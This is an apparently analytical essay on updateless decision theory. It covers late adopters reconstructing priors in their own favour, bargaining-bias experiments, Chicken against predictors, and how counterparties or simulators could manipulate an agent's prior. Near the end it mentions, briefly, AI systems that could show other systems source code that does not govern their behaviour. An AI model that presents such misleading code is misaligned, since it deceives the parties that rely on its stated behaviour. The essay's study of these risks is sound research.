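The argument for the other direction is geometric. Each policy is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its value if the agent is strong and whose vertical coordinate is its value if the agent is weak. Keeping is at (0, 0) and giving is at (−1, 3). By randomizing between the two, the agent can reach any point on the line segment joining them. An admissible policy lies on the upper right edge of the reachable points, and one can draw a straight line through it with no reachable points beyond the line. The slope of that line gives the prior. The line through both keeping and giving corresponds to s = 3/4, where the two policies tie. Tilting the line around either point gives the values of s that favour only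 that policy.

Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) shows why the theorem needs randomizing. Suppose three policies are worth (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2) in two worlds. Neither of the first two dominates (2, 2), yet under every prior at least one of them is worth 5.5 or more. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth 5.5 in both worlds, and that does dominate (2, 2). (If others predict the agent, it has to toss the coin before they examine it, so that the mixture really earns the average.)

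Statisticians can use the theorem to avoid bad policies, because anyone who maximizes expected value under a prior with no zero probabilities will never choose a dominated policy. But a late adopter can't use it to choose between keeping and giving, because showing that a policy is best under some prior shows only that no other policy dominates it, and neither keeping nor giving is dominated.

The theorem does rule out using a different prior for each deal. Suppose a second counterparty makes the usual offer but pays only 2 units, so that giving is best when s is below 2/3. An agent that refuses the 3-unit deal and accepts the 2-unit one ends up with −1 if strong and 2 if weak. Accepting only the 3-unit deal would have given it −1 and 3. No single s supports the dominated choice, since s would have to be both above 3/4 and below 2/3. But an agent that wants to keep everything can announce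 an s of 0.99, apply it consistently to both deals, and refuse both.

Raising the prior from 0.7 to 0.8 is enough, so the agent doesn't need a figure as extreme as 0.99. It could make that change by choosing a convenient reference class or description language.

### Whether an agent would cheat itself

One might reply that a consistent agent has nothing to gain from slanting the prior, because it wants to follow the best policy and a slanted prior leads it to a worse one. If it reconstructs an s of 0.6 as 0.8, it loses 0.6 units on average, just as it did with hindsight bias.

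This is a good reply for an agent that knows its prior and cares only about its policy's expected value under that prior. But a late adopter has to know s to work out how much it would lose by using a slanted value. Once it has persuaded itself that s is 0.8, it will calculate that keeping is right.

The reply also fails if there is no single right figure. Suppose the agent thinks any figure from 0.6 to 0.9 would be reasonable. Picking 0.8 then breaks no standard it accepts, and by its present beliefs it saves a unit.

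Mixed motives are another problem. An agent that acted on its posteriors for years may still care partly about doing well in the actual world. Or one party may reconstruct the prior while another acts on it. For example, an AI could faithfully follow its designers' prior while the designers, who get to keep the unit, decide what that prior was.

And an agent can favour itself without meaning to.

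### Evidence from bargaining experiments

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer studied this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants played the two sides in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them.

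*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Before bargaining, each participant wrote down what settlement would be fair from a neutral point of view. Each also guessed what a real judge had awarded, and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, or 50 cents of real money. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

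Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, while others learned it only after reading everything and writing down their estimates. Pairs that knew their sides from the start settled less often, although they had the same facts and the same money at stake. A late adopter resembles them because it knows that it is strong before it reviews the evidence about s.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Participants who knew their side first again settled less often, entirely because they gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped them. But the effect was much smaller than in the 1995 experiment, and a Bayesian analysis of the replication favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems generous because it supports the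 direction of the original result but not its size.

In a follow-up, *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students, who all knew their sides before reading about it. The researchers asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs that listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
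| Average amount by which the plaintiff's guess of the award exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

There were only 49 pairs, and the 4% is a single pair. Still, a late adopter could easily copy the exercise by listing the reasons to think s is on the other side of 3/4. In earlier work, telling participants about the bias made no difference. They expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

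People also tend to favour principles that suit them. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25, and participants said how much another should get for working ten. The average answer was $35.24 from participants who had supposedly worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 from those who had supposedly worked the seven. Equal hourly pay would have given the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would have given them $25. Both principles are defensible, as are several ways of setting s.

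Choosing a reference class has a real-life counterpart in negotiations over teachers' pay. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked union and school-district representatives which other districts they regarded as comparable. The two sides' answers differed in self-serving ways, and these differences were related to breakdowns in bargaining. As Autor notes, the representatives may have answered strategically, so the survey is weaker evidence of an honest bias than the experiments are.

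Leaving the position may not remove the bias. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) had participants act as prosecutors or defence counsel and then predict the court's ruling. The role biased their predictions even after they had stopped acting in it and could expect a substantial reward for accuracy.

Most of these participants were students playing for small stakes, and the results needn't carry over to an artificial agent. But people could do worse at the late adopter's task, because participants would eventually learn the judge's award, a definite number, whereas nobody may ever be able to tell a late adopter that its s was wrong.

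### A procedure published in advance

A strong agent can't tailor a procedure that it published before the contest. For example, it might have announced that s would be the share of players with the same amount of training who came out strong in the last ten contests. The agent might still have turned out weak then, so a slanted procedure could have worked against it.

The drawback is that the agent has to accept the procedure's mistakes, even if it later discovers that the contest records were wrong or that training hardly matters. If it allows itself corrections, it will probably look hardest for the ones that raise s. Applying the procedure also takes some judgement, for instance about which contests to count and who had the same amount of training.

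A late adopter poses a bigger difficulty because it published nothing before this contest. It could borrow a procedure that somebody else had published, but it would be choosing which one to borrow after learning the result. Suppose there are five such procedures, each with an independent 30% chance of giving an s above 3/4. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. To pass Hanson's test, the agent would have to pick a procedure that it would also have picked if it were weak.

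### A default that many agents share

If many agents use the same default prior, no single agent can adjust it, and others can easily see when one departs from it. But a shared prior ignores real differences between agents. Suppose all contestants use an s of 1/2, so that every strong contestant gives. An untrained contestant whose honest s is 0.5 gains one unit from this, while a trained one whose honest s is 0.9 loses 0.6 units. If the two kinds are equally common, the default gains contestants an average of 0.2 units each, but the trained ones would do better using their own honest s.

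With separate defaults of 0.5 and 0.9, the trained contestants would keep their units and the average gain would rise to half a unit. The defaults would be more accurate, but every strong contestant would have a reason to describe itself as trained. More categories would further improve accuracy, but would also give contestants more chances to argue about which category they belong in.

An agent can also favour itself by choosing which group to join. If it already knows it is strong, it loses a unit by joining a group whose default is below 3/4, but nothing if the default is above 3/4. To prevent this choice, someone else would have to assign the agent to a group, or the agent would have to join before the contest. Even then, agents with different starting beliefs may not agree on a default, and whoever sets it has the same freedom as a single late adopter, with much more at stake.

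### Acting only where a set of priors agrees

An agent that can't settle on one prior could keep a set of them and give only if all of them favour giving. This works well when the stakes are lopsided. With Omega, every chance of heads above 1/101 favours paying, so people with very different opinions about the coin can agree to pay. In the transfer example, all priors from 0.5 to 0.7 favour giving, but a set from 0.7 to 0.8 includes some that favour giving and some that don't.

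If some priors in the set support giving and others don't, the agent needs a fallback. If the fallback is to keep the unit, a strong agent only has to get one figure above 3/4 into the set, which is easier than defending that figure as the right one. If the fallback is to give, the counterparty only has to get one figure below 3/4 into the set. Including every possible prior would remove the discretion over which ones to include, but such a set is always split over whether to give.

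The rule can also make the agent pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose the set runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the agent is offered both the usual deal and a mirror-image deal, in which it hands over 1 unit if weak and receives 3 if strong. The usual deal has an expected loss of 0.2 units when s is 0.8, and the mirror-image deal has the same expected loss when s is 0.2. An agent that requires agreement on each deal separately therefore refuses both. Accepting both would have earned it 2 units whether it was strong or weak, so refusing both is not best under any prior.

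The agent can avoid the waste by judging the two deals together, because accepting both is better under every prior in the set. It then has to decide which deals to group, and a strong agent would rather leave out the ones in which it pays.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Garrabrant and Diffractor's bargaining idea doesn't require the agent to choose the final weights directly. Demski gives a concrete version in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out how well each would do under a fallback policy, which is to act on the posterior. It then picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. (It has to exclude policies that leave a hypothesis worse off. As a commenter points out, two losses also multiply to a positive number.)

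Suppose an agent is offered a deal and its mirror image. Under the fallback, it acts on its posterior and never hands anything over, so it earns nothing from either deal. Accepting both gains 2 units if strong and 2 if weak, for a product of 4, which is the highest available. An agent that used an s of 0.9 would accept only the mirror-image deal, gaining 3 if strong and losing 1 if weak. Demski calls the agent's starting prior its "honest" prior and the one implied by the bargain a "fair" prior. The complete class theorem guarantees that a fair prior exists, because the bargain never selects a dominated policy when both sides can gain. Here any s between 1/4 and 3/4 makes accepting both deals the best policy.

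Bargaining prevents the agent from sacrificing one hypothesis entirely to another. In Demski's puppies example, the agent gave the hypotheses equal weight and made rainbows everywhere when each hypothesis also counted value in the other world. Under the bargain, it makes either puppies or rainbows, depending on which people turn out to value, because the fallback guarantees a value of 90 under the puppy hypothesis, while rainbows everywhere would have no value under it.

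A commenter objects that if both hypotheses really care about both worlds equally, the agent should make only rainbows, which are easier to make. Demski replies that people have true values which the weights only estimate, and that bargaining is better by those values, whatever they are. This claim is too strong, because if people do value rainbows, making them everywhere is worth 200 and the bargain only 100. Bargaining protects people against the worst case but leaves them worse off if the favoured hypothesis was correct.

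When the method is applied to the transfer example alone, the agent keeps its unit even if s was 0.1, which is disappointing. Giving would leave the strong side one unit worse off than the fallback, with nothing in return. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* acknowledges the same difficulty in counterfactual mugging, where the side that pays has no reason to bargain. Its calculation in which an agent with $500 pays Omega twice assumes that both sides would otherwise end up with nothing. If they would otherwise keep their $500, the agent never pays.

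So the choice of fallback matters a great deal. If the fallback in the transfer example were giving, keeping the unit would leave the weak side 3 units worse off, so the agent would have to hand it over.

The agent can also influence the result by how it divides up the hypotheses. Suppose it lists nine ways of being strong and one way of being weak, and can accept part of a deal. The gain if the agent is strong then appears in the product nine times. The product is highest when the agent accepts all of the mirror-image deal but only 60% of the usual one, which raises the gain if strong to 2.4 and lowers the gain if weak to 0.8.

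Demski suggests reducing this effect by weighting each hypothesis by its probability. One standard way is to raise each gain to the power of that probability. Splitting the strong hypothesis into nine parts then makes no difference, because the parts' probabilities still add up to s. But the answer now depends on the honest prior. If s is 0.5, the agent accepts both deals in full, but if s is 0.9, it again accepts only 60% of the usual one. A strong agent that wants to give less can again do so by raising s.

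The agent could also block a bargain by adding a hypothesis that reverses every value in an existing one. Any policy that helps one of the two then hurts the other, and a policy that affects neither makes the product of all the hypotheses' gains zero, however much the rest gain. Demski expects very broad sets of hypotheses, like those common in machine learning, to often contain such opposites. A possible remedy is to protect only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, designed so that it very probably includes human values, but somebody would have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

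## How counterparties could exploit the reconstruction

In the transfer example, a strong agent hands over its unit if its reconstructed value of s is below 3/4, so the counterparty gains from anything that lowers s. The counterparty can't change the result of the contest, but it may be able to influence which possibilities the agent considers, what the agent thinks it would have received if weak, or which positions it counts. The best-developed case in the literature is a game in which one player gains by making the other think of something new.

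### Chicken against a predictor

*Open-minded updatelessness* uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or dares (drives straight on). Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but knows how she will respond to each of its moves. She gets 0, her best result, if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. Alice always dares when the predictor swerves, so she only has to decide how to respond to a dare.

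An ordinary predictor does whatever is best for itself given Alice's policy. It dares if she would swerve on seeing a dare, but swerves if she would dare regardless, in which case she never has to carry out the threat. Macé points out that, in game theory terms, Alice is the leader and the predictor is the follower, because it responds to her policy even though it moves first.

Now suppose that some predictors dare whatever Alice's policy is. The post calls this type "crazy", and p is its prior probability. If Alice always dares, she gets 0 against an ordinary predictor and −10 against a crazy one, or −10p on average. If she swerves when dared, she gets −1 against both. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10. If p is 0.05, an updateless Alice still dares after seeing a dare, even though she can then be sure that the predictor is crazy and that she will crash.

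The late adopter's problem appears when Alice has never considered that some predictors might always dare. She plans to dare, expecting the predictor to swerve, but it dares, and she then thinks of this new type. This is awareness growth, and she can't handle it by conditioning because her old prior didn't include the new type. She has to construct a prior over the longer list of types, as if she had known about both from the start. If she gives each type the same probability, p is 1/2, daring is worth −5, and she swerves.

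An ordinary predictor can foresee that a dare will bring the other type to Alice's mind and that she will then rebuild her prior and swerve, so it dares. If she had stuck to her original plan, it would have swerved and she would have lost nothing.

### Two rules for a growing prior

The simplest protection is to ignore awareness growth and keep to the original plan, which the post calls being closed-minded. A closed-minded Alice drives on as if the new type didn't exist, so an ordinary predictor swerves. But her plan can't account for anything she failed to think of at the start. It may also no longer make sense, for example if she discovers that the game's rules forbid the move it prescribes.

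The post defines two open-minded alternatives. Under the first, which it calls ex ante optimal, an agent whose awareness has grown replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the outset. It then follows the best policy by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Alice swerves if her rebuilt prior sets p to 1/2.

The second rule aims to make the agent unexploitable. An agent is exploitable if an adversary's best move can make it aware of something new, and its new best policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have, judged by the agent's new beliefs. Under the second rule, the agent follows the first rule unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew, which for Alice means daring.

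No rule can always be both optimal by the rebuilt prior and unexploitable, because Alice has only two options after the dare. When p is above 1/10, swerving is optimal, since its payoff of −1 is better than the expected −10p from daring. But swerving gets her −1 against an ordinary predictor, where her old policy would have got her 0.

This argument leaves out random policies, which would narrow the conflict without removing it. Suppose the ordinary predictor has the same payoffs as Alice and can foresee her odds but not the outcome of her draw. If she dares slightly more than one time in ten after seeing a dare, the predictor prefers to swerve. Her average payoff against the type that always dares is then about −1.9, so the policy is worth about −1.9p overall. That beats swerving as long as p is below about 0.53. If p is 1/2, she could therefore deter the ordinary predictor and still do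 slightly better than by swerving. If p is 0.6, swerving is again the best policy and is again exploitable.

*Open-minded updatelessness* favors the first rule and argues that the second puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. In Chicken this seems right if Alice trusts her rebuilt prior. At p = 1/2, she loses 1 unit under the first rule and an average of 5 under the second. The post also acknowledges that an agent following the first rule might later prefer to become closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate and so works better as a commitment.

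### Planting possibilities

Commenters on the post disagree about how much the first rule achieves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the earlier post on commitment races, argues that agents could race to influence one another's reconstructed priors. If an agent did something crazy that others had not expected, they might give that possibility substantial weight in their reconstructed priors. Giving in might then be their best policy under those priors. Agents that foresee this have a reason to commit to crazy strategies quickly, which is the race that updateless choice was supposed to prevent.

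The reply in the paper's defense is that this situation is no worse than one in which everyone was aware of everything from the start. A fully aware Alice with a p above 1/10 would have wanted to swerve, and ordinary predictors would have exploited that too. Kokotajlo answers that people who give in to threats are exploitable in the ordinary sense, even if they would have wanted to give in had they known the threat was coming. Clifton clarifies that the earlier reply was about knowing from the start that crazy types were possible, not about being sure of meeting one. Clifton adds that revising a prior after awareness growth only gives others a reason to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know in advance.

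Clifton's argument shows that an agent loses nothing by learning of a possibility late if it ends up with the prior a fully aware agent would have had. But an adversary doesn't have to make Alice fully aware. Suppose there are twelve equally likely types of predictor. Eleven swerve if Alice always dares, and the twelfth always dares. The true probability p of the twelfth type is 1/12, so daring is worth about −0.83 and she should dare. If she knows only one of the eleven and the predictor shows her only the twelfth, she puts p at 1/2 and swerves, for −1, which is worse than if she had learned nothing and dared.

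The same thing can happen in the transfer example without anyone lying. Earlier, the agent set s at 4/5 because it distinguished four ways of being strong and only one of being weak. If the counterparty mentions that the agent could also have been weak through a late injury, s falls to 4/6, or about 0.67, and the agent should now give. The agent can look for more ways of being strong, but it needs three more to get s back above 3/4.

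A more careful prior would not depend so directly on the number of possibilities. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires an agent to keep the ratios between its old credences when it thinks of something new. If Alice already considered patient predictors three times as likely as impatient ones, they stay three times as likely. But the rule doesn't directly limit the weight of the new possibility, which is what the adversary wants to raise. *Open-minded updatelessness* notes that philosophers have also objected to the rule because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

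Kokotajlo's race also depends on which commitments Alice counts. Suppose half of all predictors have visibly thrown away their steering wheels, but nine in ten of those did so only because they foresaw that she would yield when she saw this. If she had a policy of never yielding, they would have kept their wheels. Only 5% of all predictors would dare whatever her policy was, so p is 0.05 and she should dare. If she took every missing steering wheel as a sign of the crazy type, she would reward the predictors that are reacting to her policy.

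This answer doesn't cover predictors that commit before they know anything about Alice. By the post's definition, a predictor that dares because it wrongly expects her to swerve is crazy. Another commenter says a crazy opponent is interchangeable with an ordinary one that committed first. If many agents commit early because they expect others to yield, p really is high and yielding may be Alice's best policy. If those expectations depend on how agents like her usually behave, her yielding is part of the reason p is high. Kokotajlo is therefore right that the first rule doesn't end the race.

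Kokotajlo also concedes that a reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than a posterior. If an agent has already considered a possibility, seeing it happen changes only the agent's posterior. An agent can also reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which might make it more cautious about committing. One of the post's authors accepts this suggestion, but replies that the agent still has to decide what to do once it thinks of the specific possibility.

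### False claims about what would have happened

Unlike Omega, a real counterparty might lie. In the transfer example, the agent already knows that it is strong when the counterparty says, "I would have given you 3 units if you had been weak." The agent can't check this claim against what happened, because it was never weak.

Let h be the chance that the claim is true, and suppose that this doesn't depend on how the contest went. Giving is then worth

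3h(1 − s) − s.

When s is 0.5, the agent should give only if h is above 1/3, but when s is 0.7, h has to be above 7/9. So an agent whose prior is well below the threshold can trust somewhat doubtful claims, while one close to the threshold needs to be nearly sure.

A liar can get around this by claiming a larger gift. If the supposed gift was B units and s is 0.5, giving is best when h is above 1/B, so an agent told of a 1,000-unit gift should give even if the chance that the claim is true is only slightly above one in a thousand. The same problem affects counterfactual mugging. With a fair coin, an agent should pay a stranger $100 if there is more than a 1% chance that the stranger would have paid $10,000. The agent can resist ever larger claims only if its credence in them falls at least as fast as the claimed amounts rise. That is plausible for claims about money, since few strangers have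 $10 million to give away, but less so for claims by beings with unknown powers.

A policy of paying anyone who tells such a story also gives liars a reason to seek out the agent, and they need to approach it only when it is strong. With an s of 0.5, each honest counterparty is worth one unit to the agent on average, while each liar costs it half a unit, because the agent pays only if it is strong. Paying without proof is therefore worthwhile only if there are fewer than two liars for every honest counterparty. Telling the story costs almost nothing, so there could easily be more liars than that.

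Evidence from before the contest would be better. An honest counterparty might have deposited the 3 units with a third party or published its offer. It might also have paid other agents that turned out weak. If 1,000 people had the same deal and the 900 weak ones actually exist, a strong agent can ask whether the weak ones who would have given, had they been strong, received anything.

An unusual offer from one counterparty to a single agent is harder to check. An agent that chose its policy early could have asked for proof while the counterparty still risked having to pay. A late adopter has missed that chance, but its policy could require proof of an earlier offer. It would lose some honest deals, but liars would have less reason to approach it.

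### Adding positions behind the veil

The counterparty could also influence the choice of reference class behind the veil of ignorance. Suppose ten people enter a contest and eight come out strong. If the agents count all ten, s is 0.8 and the strong keep their units. The counterparty might argue that the agents should also count four people who wanted to enter but couldn't afford to, because the agents could just as easily have been among them and would then have been weak. With those four included, s is 8/14, or about 0.57, and all eight strong agents should give.

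This may be a good moral argument, and the counterparty's interest in it doesn't make it wrong. But it matters whether the four would have received the 3 units. If they wouldn't, adding them to the count makes weakness more likely without adding any gains, and giving is no better for the group than before.

The counterparty could also change the facts, for example by entering two contestants of its own who are sure to come out weak. Eight of the twelve contestants are then strong, so s is 0.67 and the eight hand over their units. The counterparty receives 8 units and gives 3 to each of the four weak contestants, but two of these are its own and return what they get, so it pays only 6 units to others. The original ten lose 2 units between them, and the counterparty gains those 2 units, less the cost of entering its contestants.

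To prevent this, the agents could count only the contestants who would have entered no matter how the agents set s. This is the same remedy as ignoring predictors that threw away their steering wheels because they expected Alice to yield. It works if the agents can tell these contestants from the counterparty's, but the counterparty has a strong incentive to make its own look ordinary. Closing the list on an early date would be easier, but it would also exclude honest contestants who entered later.

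### Agents inside simple worlds

Paul Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that agents might influence a simplicity prior, although such a prior seems safer because no one can change the length of a program. Mark Xu set out the argument at more length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Some of the short programs that Solomonoff's prior favours may compute universes in which intelligent life develops. The inhabitants could work out that agents elsewhere use a simplicity prior to make important decisions. They could then write what those agents observe in a conspicuous place in their universe, where a short program would be likely to read it. This would give their universe more weight as an explanation of the agents' observations. When the agents faced an important decision, the inhabitants could write whatever would lead them to the choice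 the inhabitants wanted.

For this to work, their program has to compete with an honest one that describes our universe and locates the agent in it. Suppose each universe takes 300 bits to describe, and locating the agent in ours takes the 111 bits that Hutter estimated for one person. The honest program is then 411 bits long. If specifying the conspicuous place takes 20 bits, and specifying which agent the manipulators chose from their possible targets takes another 40, their program is 360 bits long and would have 2^51 times the weight of the honest one. Their program is shorter because they can aim at agents whose decisions matter, while an honest program has to locate the agent among everyone.

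These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the conspicuous place took 100 bits instead of 20, the manipulators' program would be 29 bits longer than the honest one and would have less than a five-hundred-millionth of its weight. Nobody can calculate the real lengths. The manipulators would also have to guess which programming language their targets use, and different languages make different places easy to specify. Rival groups might also write conflicting messages. So the argument shows only that a simplicity prior could be open to manipulation.

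In the transfer example, a small amount of influence would be enough to change what the agent should do. In the earlier case, description lengths put s at 0.8. If manipulators add histories in which the agent turns out weak, with an eighth of the two original worlds' combined weight, s falls to 0.71 and the agent should give.

Updateless choice also makes the manipulators' task easier. To mislead an agent that conditions on its evidence, they must match its observations exactly until the moment that matters. But they can influence a late adopter through a history in which it lost the contest, even though it knows it won. They would be deliberately using the influence that Lizard World had on an updateless agent by accident.

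David Matolcsi later restated the argument in a form that doesn't depend on program lengths. Suppose an agent thinks it might be in a simulation, and that others have reason to simulate agents in its position to influence their predictions. If it believes the simulated agents greatly outnumber the real one, it will expect to see what the simulators have arranged. In this version, a late adopter can't escape the problem by giving up the simplicity prior, because any prior that gives significant weight to such simulators has the same weakness.

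The restatement also makes it clearer where one might resist the argument. An agent could doubt that anyone runs such simulations, or that there would be many of them, without settling any question about Turing machines. It could also adopt a policy of not letting the simulations affect its choices. Simulators that can predict this have no reason to run them, just as a predictor has no reason to throw away its steering wheel if it foresees that Alice will never yield. But the agent then needs to distinguish worlds created to influence it from worlds that would exist anyway, and it can't tell them apart by program length.

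### Whether the late adopter gains

A late adopter might accept some exploitation as the price of deals that are good for it on average. But it gets those deals only if counterparties could predict that it would give. Let a be the chance that a counterparty would have paid a weak version of an agent that gives when strong, and let b be the same chance for an agent that keeps. By the earlier prior, giving is better than keeping by

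3(a − b)(1 − s) − s.

With a perfect predictor, a is 1 and b is 0, so this becomes the usual 3 − 4s. When s is 0.5, giving is worthwhile only if a exceeds b by more than 1/3.

Before the contest, the late adopter had always acted on its posteriors. A counterparty that judged it by that record would have expected it to keep its unit and would have paid a weak version nothing, so a and b are both 0. Giving then loses half a unit on average even under a prior with s at 0.5, so an updateless agent should refuse. The agent has reason to give only if it thinks the counterparty could have foreseen both its later change of mind and the s it would then reconstruct. Most people and institutions could not have done this, though a predictor like Omega could.

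DiGiovanni, an AI safety researcher, makes the related point that agents tend to prosper when others who observe them respond in ways that help them. Acting as it would have wanted to commit itself to act doesn't help an agent that never had a chance to influence anyone by committing. DiGiovanni therefore expects selection to work against agents that pay in a truly one-off counterfactual mugging. This undercuts the idea that late adopters would generally end up richer. It doesn't show that paying is irrational, since defenders of updateless choice already accept that paying loses money once the coin has landed tails.

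An agent that settles on a method now can still benefit in later contests if others can predict the method's results. Suppose s is 0.5 and the counterparty values a unit from a strong agent at 5. If the counterparty is sure that the agent will give, the deal is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1 to the counterparty and also 1 to the agent. If the method is vague, and the counterparty thinks it is equally likely to produce a figure above or below 3/4, the counterparty expects only 1.25 from the agent and would have to pay 1.5. It therefore makes no offer, and the agent loses a deal that both sides would have wanted. The counterparty needs to be more than 60% sure that the agent would give before the deal is worth offering.

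Publishing the program that calculates s would help only if others could confirm that the agent uses it. As DiGiovanni says of AI systems that read one another's source code, an agent may have the motive and the ability to show code that doesn't govern its behaviour.

If counterparties understand the agent's fixed method, they also know what to change to influence the result. If the agent weights all the possibilities it knows equally, they can mention new ones, and if it uses the share of strong contestants, they can enter weak ones. To keep s predictable and prevent tampering, the agent could base it on records that no one can alter any more, such as the results of the last ten contests before a certain date.

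Even so, a counterparty can choose whom to approach. Suppose the old records give an s of 0.5, but agents with a certain kind of training come out strong nine times in ten. A counterparty that knows this can make its offer only to them. They accept, and each loses 0.6 units on average. The counterparty has found the cases in which their method goes wrong, much like an Omega that searches for false statements to bet on, but it hasn't influenced the method itself. The agents could refuse any offer that isn't open to all contestants, but they would then miss some honest offers made to one agent alone.

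Agents could also commit to a method but leave room for exceptions. Clifton, in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, suggests that agents might commit to using some protocol to agree on a shared model of the world, and then to dividing the gains by an accepted rule such as the Nash bargaining solution. A trusted "deliberation module" could release an agent from the protocol if the other side gave the module convincing reasons. Kokotajlo likes the idea but stresses that the module must not itself be a coward or a bully. It should reason about general principles, not about which answer would work best against the current opponent. Kokotajlo also wants a commitment vague enough to suit many kinds of agents, but is wary because other commitments that once seemed good turned out to be dangerous.

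An exception for good reasons makes the agent harder to predict and lets the counterparty look for arguments that the module will accept. The agent would benefit from the exception only if the module were better at recognizing bad arguments than the counterparty was at inventing them. The agent most needs protection from counterparties that can predict it in detail, and this is hardest to achieve against them because they can first test their arguments on a simulated copy of the module.

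Clifton's defence of open-mindedness covers part of this problem. If an agent knows of specific reasons others would punish or exploit it for staying open-minded, and gives them enough weight, the ex ante optimal rule can be to stop. If it knows of no such reasons, Clifton thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will do more harm than good. That is reasonable when the agent has no idea what it will meet, but a late adopter facing a counterparty that wants its unit already has a specific reason for caution, even if it can't tell which of its assumptions the counterparty will try to change.
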